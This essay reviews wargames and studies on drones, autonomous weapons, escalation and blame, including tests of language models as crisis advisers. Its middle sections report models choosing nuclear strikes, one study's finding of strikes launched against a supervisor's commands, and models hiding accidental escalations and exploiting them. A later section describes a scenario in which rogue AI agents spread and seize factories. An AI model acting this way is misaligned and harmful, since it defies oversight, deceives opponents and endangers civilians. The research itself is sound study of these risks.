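All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes. One chose a single missile launcher, which an aircraft could hit from friendly airspace. Another chose military hangars, hoping to kill few people, and the third would have attacked any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. An Army colonel said, "The gloves are off," but the teams chose their targets carefully because they did not want a wider war.

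The players talked more about practical matters than about revenge. Teams that had lost a crew wanted to make another attack harder and to protect America's reputation. The drone teams also worried about looking weak, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, but thought a smaller response would be enough.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for such a clean split, even with only seven games. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes in any scenario, the chance of random assignment giving the crewed aircraft to exactly those three was only 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar shootdown, offering them five responses that ranged from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone, even compared with cases where the pilot of the crewed aircraft survived, whether he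 was captured or rescued. So deaths are only part of the explanation, and officers seem to see an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself.

This is hard to apply to an automated accident because the games concern a country that loses its own drone. When a drone kills people on the ground, as in Zaporizhzhia, the country deciding whether to retaliate has lost people, and the attacking drone's lack of a pilot does not reduce that loss. The teams with the dead crew are a better guide, and all of them wanted to strike. But they knew that Katunia had fired on purpose. Lin-Greenberg did not test how officers would react to deaths that a malfunction might have caused.

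Retaliation may also become more likely if drones make up a large part of a country's defences. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring a stronger response, especially from states with small fleets. His players could accept the loss of one Predator because the United States had plenty of other aircraft. A government that had lost half its interceptors would have a practical reason to retaliate, even if it felt no anger.

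### Shootdowns in 2015 and 2019

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases make an unusually close comparison because they involved the same countries, but they differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. The drone was at first only suspected to be Russian, so Russia could stay silent about it, which it could not do about a jet. By the second shootdown, Russia may also have been reacting to an apparent pattern. Even then, the strikes that Lin-Greenberg cites hit Turkey's partners in Syria and not Turkey itself.

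Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million in June 2019. President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference", and the United States responded with a cyberattack. Lin-Greenberg counts this as restraint, but the United States came close to a military strike. Trump wrote on Twitter that the military had been ready to hit three sites and that he had called off the attack ten minutes before it was due. A general had told him that 150 people would die, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. Software programmed to retaliate for the loss of an expensive aircraft would have gone ahead unless its designers had also made it weigh the expected deaths against that loss.

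Deaths do not always lead to retaliation either. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States assembled a large force but did not attack. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. The fighter pilot died and China detained the American crew (Breaking Defense, *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, 2024), but the two countries settled the matter without fighting.

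Lin-Greenberg developed his argument further in a book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025). *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025), an article about the book, notes that about 100 countries now have access to military drones. In 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down the Russian drones that entered their territory. When three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. Governments seem more willing to fire at drones than at crewed aircraft, perhaps because they expect less retaliation. Players in another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames were also more willing to fire at drones.

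Lin-Greenberg warns of moral hazard, meaning that leaders who see drones as a low-risk way to use force will use it more often. If each drone incident were a tenth as likely to start a war as one with a crewed aircraft, but such incidents happened twenty times as often, the overall risk would double. He also says nobody yet knows what will change as drones become more autonomous.

### Wargames with automated forces

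*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the research institute RAND, draws on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of the machines led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between governments, especially signals meant to de-escalate.

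Autonomous weapons could make a threat more believable by preventing the person who made it from backing out. Keating describes an example from a 2019 paper by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official. Suppose Kennedy had programmed the ships blockading Cuba to fire automatically on any Soviet vessel that tried to pass. That might have deterred Moscow, much as a driver in a game of chicken might frighten the other by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. But this works only if the other driver sees him do it. An opponent can't see a software setting, and its owner can quietly change it back. An opponent who doubts the threat may therefore test it and cause the ships to fire.

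RAND's finding and Lin-Greenberg's can both be true. In the simple escalation model, an exchange dies out if one side answers each attack with few enough of its own. An officer can do this by not retaliating for the loss of a Predator, but only if he has a chance to decide between one attack and the next. Machines that respond automatically remove that chance. RAND's evidence for this is one game in a report it calls exploratory, so it can suggest how such an escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

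Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, described in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams, partly to compare the experts' choices with those of language models. The players advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which an American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The president's first priority was protecting the lives of American service members, followed by limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation.

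In the first round, the teams planned a response and set rules for a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied what they told teams about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. In the second round, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Some teams then learned that China wanted to escalate, and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo.

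China's behaviour affected what the teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. The players therefore seem to have cared more about the other government's response than about the weapon's technical quality. This suggests that a calm reaction from the injured side could help, while an angry one could make things worse.

The researchers classified the possible actions as aggressive or de-escalatory. Of the teams that acted aggressively in the first round, 94% did so again in the second. Of those that first took de-escalatory action, 65% turned to aggressive action after the accident. The accident may not explain all of this aggression, because every team went through it and there was no comparison group.

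The Hoover players played the government whose weapon had caused the casualties. They also knew for certain that the weapon had malfunctioned, which Chinese leaders would not have known. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the injured side would believe an apology.

In autumn 2025, Keating took part in a similar Hoover game, playing one of several senior Chinese military leaders advising President Xi. In the scenario, American and Chinese forces were gathering around Taiwan, and Chinese militia had already fired on an American helicopter. A naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area. The system had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's team let him use it, provided a person approved each shot.

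In the script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops. American politicians demanded payback, US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and the United States came close to a formal alliance with Taiwan. The game's designers scripted all of this, so the events are not evidence of how a real American government would behave. The players' choices are better evidence, and every group kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

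RAND's players were more willing to let their machines act autonomously. The two games had different rules and took place years apart, so the difference could have many causes. Neither result reliably predicts what would happen in wartime, when jamming can push armies towards autonomy whatever their leaders might prefer.

Another exercise gives some support to the idea that drones can calm a crisis. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) ran it with the Hoover Institution to test safety rules for uncrewed vehicles. According to Breaking Defense, it was set six years in the future, in the South China Sea. The United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and American and Chinese forces deployed large numbers of drones in the air, on the water and underwater. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes what seems to be the same exercise,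 with the area so crowded with autonomous systems that war seemed about to break out.

An article in War on the Rocks (2024) reports that such exercises suggest the safety rules may not work in a full-blown crisis, but that uncrewed systems could make one more stable. The point about stability fits Lin-Greenberg's results, since a leader has less to avenge when an opponent sinks an uncrewed boat than when it sinks a ship with 300 sailors.

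### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 are a chance to compare these ideas with a real conflict. Keating writes that it was probably the first conflict between nuclear-armed rivals in which both sides used AI-augmented weapons. But most of the publicly available figures come from the two governments, and each disputed the other's.

The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. Over the next two days both countries sent large numbers of drones across the border. Pakistan said on 8 May that it had brought down 25 Israeli-made Harop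 loitering munitions. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 places in a single night. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases and Pakistan attacked Indian bases in return. They agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

The drone fighting lasted two days before the conflict escalated to attacks on air bases. If lost drones were all that mattered, both sides might have kept shooting them down and claiming success without going further. Using drones could still have slowed the escalation, because hundreds of crewed aircraft crossing the border would surely have been harder to tolerate. But the moral hazard that Lin-Greenberg describes is just as visible, since drones let both governments keep attacking without risking more pilots. He never claimed that drones would make leaders disregard people who had already died, and this crisis began with 26 deaths.

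The fighting also showed little sign of being a flash war. It escalated over days, with briefings and political decisions between the main steps, and no public evidence suggests that one side's software was reacting to the other's. Some of the drones could probably do part of their work autonomously, but that alone does not create a loop of automated responses. After the missile attacks on air bases, leaders still had time to reach a ceasefire, which they did within a day.

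Secrecy may have helped limit escalation. India did not confirm that it had lost any aircraft until 31 May, three weeks after the fighting ended, and Pakistan had no captured pilot to show on television. But Keating writes that false reports on social media pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions.

### What makes restraint more likely

Restraint is easiest when only machines are lost. If two drones destroy each other over the sea, both governments can treat the loss as an expense. If one of them falls on a block of flats and kills people, their government has a reason to respond, though it may still accept that the deaths were an accident. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, which caused a diplomatic crisis but no fighting. Keating notes that China's military was much smaller then and relations were better, and he thinks something similar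 could start a war today.

More time lets leaders correct their first impression. In the reciprocal-fear game, A's estimate of 57% could fall again if B explained what had happened, if inspectors found a fault or if no second attack came. A leader who has to decide within minutes must act on the 57% estimate. Weapons can shorten that time without anyone intending it. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear policy scholar whom Keating interviewed, imagines the United States trying to hit a Chinese target with a long-range, non-nuclear missile. The launch fails, so an AI system that manages the battle assigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast as an efficient substitute. This leaves Chinese leaders seconds instead of minutes to decide whether they are under nuclear attack.

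Leaders can also leave a loss unanswered more easily if it stays secret. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down the American spy plane flown by Gary Powers and captured him, and a summit between the two countries' leaders collapsed. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would probably have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, because both governments would have preferred to say nothing. But players in his wargames saw that if a government stays silent, the other side may conclude that it can do the same again. An attack on a city is hardly ever secret, so leaders would also have to deal with an angry public.

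These conditions may explain why some experts are much less worried than others. In 2025 RAND researchers examined six ways in which AI could lead to a major war and concluded that it probably would not. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but that arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines make people more likely to choose war. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, are more alarmed. They think AI can already worsen leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

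The record so far gives the sceptics some support. The United States did not go to war over the aircraft it lost in 1962, 1969 and 2019, nor did China over its embassy or Russia over its jet. But in each case the leaders had at least several hours to decide and faced a single incident. None had to decide while more attacks were arriving and they were still trying to find out who had ordered the first.

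## How AI advisers behave in simulated crises

A leader in that position may ask an AI system what has happened and what to do next. Armed forces already use AI to speed up decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that in the war against Iran, the American military's Maven system gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes US agencies exploring AI that would propose courses of action and advise commanders under pressure.

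*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the person who makes the final decision can still be choosing from options that an AI wrote.

The advisers would probably be large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have tested these models mostly in simulated nuclear crises, which are far more extreme than a drone crash that kills three people. The tests are therefore more useful for learning how advice can go wrong than for predicting what a model would recommend after such a crash.

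### The first experiments

In an early test, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reused the design, reports that all five models in the original test escalated, in no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally did something extreme.

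GPT-4-Base, the model that escalated most, was the only one that had not been trained using people's ratings of its answers. This gave some reason to hope that such training would solve the problem. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models that found similar risks, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's commands, and found that better reasoning did not remove them.

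Unlike the other tests, the Hoover Institution experiment by Lamparth and colleagues put language models and human experts through the same crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, studied longer crises in which each side could build a reputation and learn from the other's moves. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

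On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level.

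| Model | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate how often nuclear weapons were detonated, because two of the options above a tactical strike are only threats. The last column also needs correcting, because GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It twice chose an option just short of that, and a rule simulating accidents raised the action to the maximum. Gemini chose all-out war once.

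Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices.

Threats did not make opponents give way either. After 268 nuclear-level actions, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

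Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the instructions make it less puzzling. According to one briefing, backing down would drive away allies, and according to another, the side that struck first would probably survive. The rules also awarded territory for using force. People given the same briefings and scoring might not have conceded much either.

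Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 far more than the other two models. In games without one, it crossed the threshold of nuclear use 17% of the time and lost all four matches against the others. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed that threshold in every game and won six of the eight. On the last turn of one game, its stated reason for a nuclear strike was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

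The games with deadlines also had different plots, such as an enemy about to overthrow the government, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He thinks the deadline mattered most, because the model changed in a similar way across several plots. The mildest plot, a race for mining rights, supports his view because GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons before time ran out, even though the country's survival was not at risk. If an official tells an AI adviser after an automated attack that the president must decide within the hour, the deadline alone might make the advice more aggressive.

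The outcome also depended on which models played each other, so, as in the simple model of automated fire, nobody could have predicted it by testing one side's software alone. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played itself, nuclear weapons were used on the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh.

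### When the escalation was an accident

The accident rule makes Payne's games more relevant to an automated clash than most nuclear simulations are. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The software then told that model about the accident but showed its opponent only the action. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

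The instructions prompted the models to consider revealing accidents, which they could do in public statements, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. In one game, Gemini wrote that its accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and that it would use this reputation to secure its gains.

Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what others do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. That is a little harsh, because Claude went beyond its announced intention in 60 to 70% of its choices at the higher nuclear levels, so an opponent who assumed a sudden escalation was deliberate would usually have been right. A government that often does more than it announces will likewise struggle to convince anyone that its drone malfunctioned.

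When a leader's weapon has just killed people by mistake, admitting the fault early may be the best chance of preventing retaliation. These models did not admit fault on 46 turns with an accident. However, they were playing leaders who wanted to win, and a model asked for ways to calm the crisis might well make an admission its first suggestion.

### One model, three different results

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked simpler questions but many more of them. Their benchmark, released in August 2026, has 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Half of the scenarios concern escalation. In these, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. Eight American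 and Chinese models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23% of the escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. The gap could be a bias, but it could also reflect real differences between the two countries' policies.

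The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% it chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an official who asks it five times has a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Someone who already wants to hit back could keep asking until the model recommends it.

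Touchent (2026) got very different results from a harsher test in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* Nine models advised Alpha, a fictional country competing with its neighbour Beta for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. The test began after nine rounds of rising tension, and each model chose Alpha's last move on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a nuclear launch. Touchent told the models that this was an academic game, that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and that a launch would bring victory with no retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians.

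Five of the nine models launched in most runs of every scenario, even when Alpha was already winning. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when Alpha was losing badly, but in none when the two countries were level or Alpha was ahead.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of the escalation answers in the benchmark. In Payne's games it was cautious or aggressive depending largely on the deadline, and in Touchent's it launched in 93 to 100% of runs. No single result should be treated as the model's attitude to nuclear war, because each test offered different options and rewarded different things. Touchent's rules also removed almost every practical reason not to launch.

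### How much the instructions matter

Elbaum and Panter tested whether users without technical skill could make a model less aggressive. They repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B, which had little safety training. After each simulated day, they scored every country's actions, giving negative points for peace talks and 60 for a nuclear attack.

The original instructions were about 1,800 words long, and Elbaum and Panter changed or added fewer than 50. The most effective version told the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before choosing its actions, which lowered the average score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Asking the model to weigh its goals against unwanted reactions from other countries lowered the score by 28%, while giving it a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8%. Reducing the temperature,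 a setting that controls how random a model's output is, lowered the score by up to 48%.

With the normal settings, the model took roughly six nuclear actions over ten runs. With the de-escalation instruction, it took none, though the countries still became more hostile over the 14 days.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that careless instructions make the problem worse, but they tested only one model. They also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved what they wanted, and a government that lost territory because of cautious advice might soon delete the 50 words.

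Instructions can also make a model more likely to launch, sometimes by accident. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its reasoning in English, its launch rate in the scenario where Alpha was already winning rose from 40% to 93%. When Touchent told it, still in English, to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral consequences and millions of lives, though the prompt did not. Touchent suspects the reason is Japanese writing about the atomic bombings in the training data, but could not inspect that data.

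Few people drafting instructions for an AI military adviser would think to test for that, and the leader who reads the advice may never see the instructions.

### What the simulations can show about real advice

None of these models is a substitute for a human leader. A president can die in a war he starts, and he has to deal with allies and voters. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and a model has no body or family to fear for. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so they cannot tell whether 8 to 23% is a high rate. Experts might choose nuclear threats just as often. The study's multiple-choice format also leaves out much of what diplomats do, such as sending a private message or asking for more information.

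The models in these studies are also ageing. Newer versions have since replaced the models Payne tested, as he expected they soon would, and the findings of Jensen and colleagues apply only to the versions they tested.

But a model can influence a leader without resembling one. The tests show that a model's advice can change with the deadline, the country, the wording and even the language, and sometimes when nothing has changed. An army can check for this before it relies on a model. The simulations don't show how often a leader would follow such advice, because no human leader received it. Jensen and colleagues list that question as future work.

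### The person who receives the advice

The best evidence on how people use such advice comes from a much simpler task, identifying aircraft. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Horowitz and Kahn looked for automation bias, which is trusting a machine too much, as the Patriot operator did in approving the attack on the Tornado. They also looked for the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people trust their own judgement although the evidence favours the machine. Either error can kill civilians. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

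Participants had to decide whether a plane belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the plane hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice from an adviser. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

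Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to its answer about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

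The differences are modest, and switching was sometimes right because some of the advice was correct. Still, the differences suggest that a little familiarity with AI could make an official more trusting instead of more careful. People who had done well in the practice rounds were less easily swayed. This is a concern for crisis advice because hardly any leader has had practice at judging whether a drone attack was deliberate.

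Soldiers may be better than the public at resisting wrong advice from an AI. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the others. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8% and 18%.

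Cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had been properly tested. Their training may explain this, but they differed from the public in other ways and took part three years later, after chatbots had become common.

Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include cases in which the AI agreed with a person's first answer, so the person had nothing to change.

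In those easier rounds, participants could check the AI's answer against a picture guide, but a president who hears that an attack was probably deliberate has no such guide. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz contrast Petrov, who knew how his satellites could fail, with an official who receives a 94% probability of an attack from a system whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The official could ask for the underlying evidence or a second assessment if there were time.

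## Who is blamed when a machine attacks

After an automated attack, people want to know who launched it, whether anyone meant it, and who should answer for it. These are separate questions that need different evidence. Wreckage and flight paths can show where a drone came from. Its owners' intentions are harder to establish, because the evidence is in orders and software that they keep secret. Who should answer for the attack is partly a legal and moral question, so people can disagree about it even when they agree on the facts.

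Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and whether they intended it. With missiles and drones, identifying the attacker is often easier than establishing intent. The Molniya drone that hit the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia was clearly Russian, though nobody had directed it at that building. After a cyberattack, even the attacker can remain unknown for months.

### "The machine malfunctioned"

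Blaming a malfunction is convenient for both governments. The one that owns the weapon can express regret without admitting aggression or punishing an officer. The other can tell its public that the enemy didn't decide to attack, so there is no need for revenge.

In a similar case on 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. Two days later India's defence ministry expressed regret and said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation and did not get one, but it did not retaliate. The official explanation remained a technical fault until August, when India's own inquiry found human error and India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Blaming a malfunction may still have helped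 Pakistan to show restraint, though restraint was also easier because nobody had died.

If Pakistan had doubted the story, it would have struggled to check it. A drone with a warhead usually destroys its own computer when it explodes, and any logs kept elsewhere belong to the government under suspicion, which could alter them. An identical drone may work correctly in tests because the fault appears only in a certain light or against certain enemy software. A government that opened its code to inspectors would also help a rival learn how to fool the weapon. Ukrainian investigators could read the Molniya's code only because the Russians had not encrypted it. Even with the code, investigators can learn little about motive. If a drone's settings let it attack anything that looks like a vehicle, someone may have chosen them deliberately or by mistake.

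A government might also attack deliberately and claim that the weapon malfunctioned. It could do this to test the other side's defences, or to punish a rival without starting a war, and then apologise. It might also blame the machine to protect a commander who gave a bad order. There seems to be no public case of a government ordering an attack and then blaming an autonomous weapon for it, but the excuse will sound more plausible as armies buy more of these weapons. Other governments may hide a real malfunction, because admitting it would make them look weak and show opponents where the weapon fails.

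In the game from the discussion of surprise attack, a bare claim of malfunction does little to reassure the other side. After a drone strike on a radar station, A's leader put the chance of a real attack at 57%, based on 60 attacks and 45 malfunctions in 1,000 crises. Suppose that B announces a malfunction whenever one has happened, and also in 80% of real attacks, to gain time. A's leader then hears 45 true announcements and 48 false ones per 1,000 crises, so an announcement lowers his estimate only to 52%, still well above the one-third threshold for striking.

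Now suppose that B also grounds its other drones and lets inspectors examine them. A government whose drone has malfunctioned might do this in 30 of the 45 cases. One that is preparing an attack might do it in only 6 of the 60, because it needs those drones in the air. If B takes these steps, A's leader should lower his estimate of the chance that B is preparing an attack to 17% (6 out of 36), and he should wait. All these numbers are invented, but in general, a step is more reassuring the more it would hinder a government that was lying.

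### An attack with several suspects

In a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, a government did not know who had attacked it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, each with different players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

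The story began with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country, and nobody could say who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun to take over factories.

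While the players were unsure who had attacked, each suspect called for a different response. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and would need an assertive response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI were responsible, they would urgently need China's help, because both countries would have to lock down their networks before the agents spread further. The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while also asking it for help, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response.

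They therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military systems and critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was an accident. But they said that if they did not know whether more attacks were coming, they would lean towards more aggressive action, out of the same fear that drives A's leader in the game.

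The exercise applies only partly to weapons, because a drone has a launch site, may be tracked by radar, and leaves parts behind. In a war between two countries there is usually one obvious suspect, although an armed group or a third country could build a cheap drone from the same commercial parts. The exercise is more relevant to judging whether an attack was intended. The government that was attacked needs to talk to the weapon's owner if it was an accident, and to defend itself if it was deliberate. Putting forces on alert in case the attack was deliberate can ruin those talks, much as moving against China would ruin any joint effort to stop a rogue AI.

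Smith and colleagues also do not say how many players favoured each response. Every group in the script received the answer after a week, but a real government might wait much longer or receive an answer that its own leaders dispute.

### The school in Minab

The deadliest reported strike of the American and Israeli war against Iran came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, when a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Staff had been asking parents by phone to collect their children because bombs were falling on Tehran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes a father who collected his son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

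Iranian officials gave a death toll of at least 175, and Iranian state media later settled on 168. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, spent months checking names and identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Iran's government used the deaths for propaganda, but the independent count shows that the figure of 168 was roughly accurate.

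The weapon was almost certainly an American Tomahawk cruise missile, which is not autonomous. The strike is still useful evidence about blame because the US military was using AI to plan the campaign, and many people suspected that AI had caused the mistake.

Evidence about who had fired came quickly. A video showed a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next to the school, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) cites an analysis by the investigative group Bellingcat that also identified the missile. The United States was the only country in the war with Tomahawks. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that within a week, the first two stages of the military's own damage assessment had pointed to American responsibility.

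President Trump nevertheless said on 7 March that Iran had done it. In late June he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it, but suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated. Good technical evidence did not lead to an official admission, so a government whose country had lost children in such a strike would have had to decide what to do without one.

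The US military seems to have hit the school building it was aiming at without knowing that it was full of children, so the strike was neither simply deliberate nor simply accidental. The building had belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy until a fence separated them between 2013 and 2016. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in March, in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, that the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed on old data that labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used that data to set the coordinates.

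### Early claims that AI was at fault

Suspicion of AI centred on Maven, a Palantir targeting system that draws partly on Anthropic's language model Claude. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that Maven had suggested targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. By 11 March American forces had hit 5,500 targets. Air Force Times reported that on 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had been used to identify the school as a target. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths in the wider campaign.

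Officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites sources, including former military officials, who said that the AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets, while a naval base would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades. He thinks AI might have prevented the strike, because comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet would have revealed the school.

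Albergotti's title overstates what he could establish. His sources were anonymous, the inquiry was unfinished, and the Washington Post gives Maven a larger part in choosing targets than he does. AI could also have contributed without picking the school. If software lets commanders attack thousands of targets within days, analysts have less time to check each one, and three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have had an up-to-date check. It is still unclear what part, if any, AI played.

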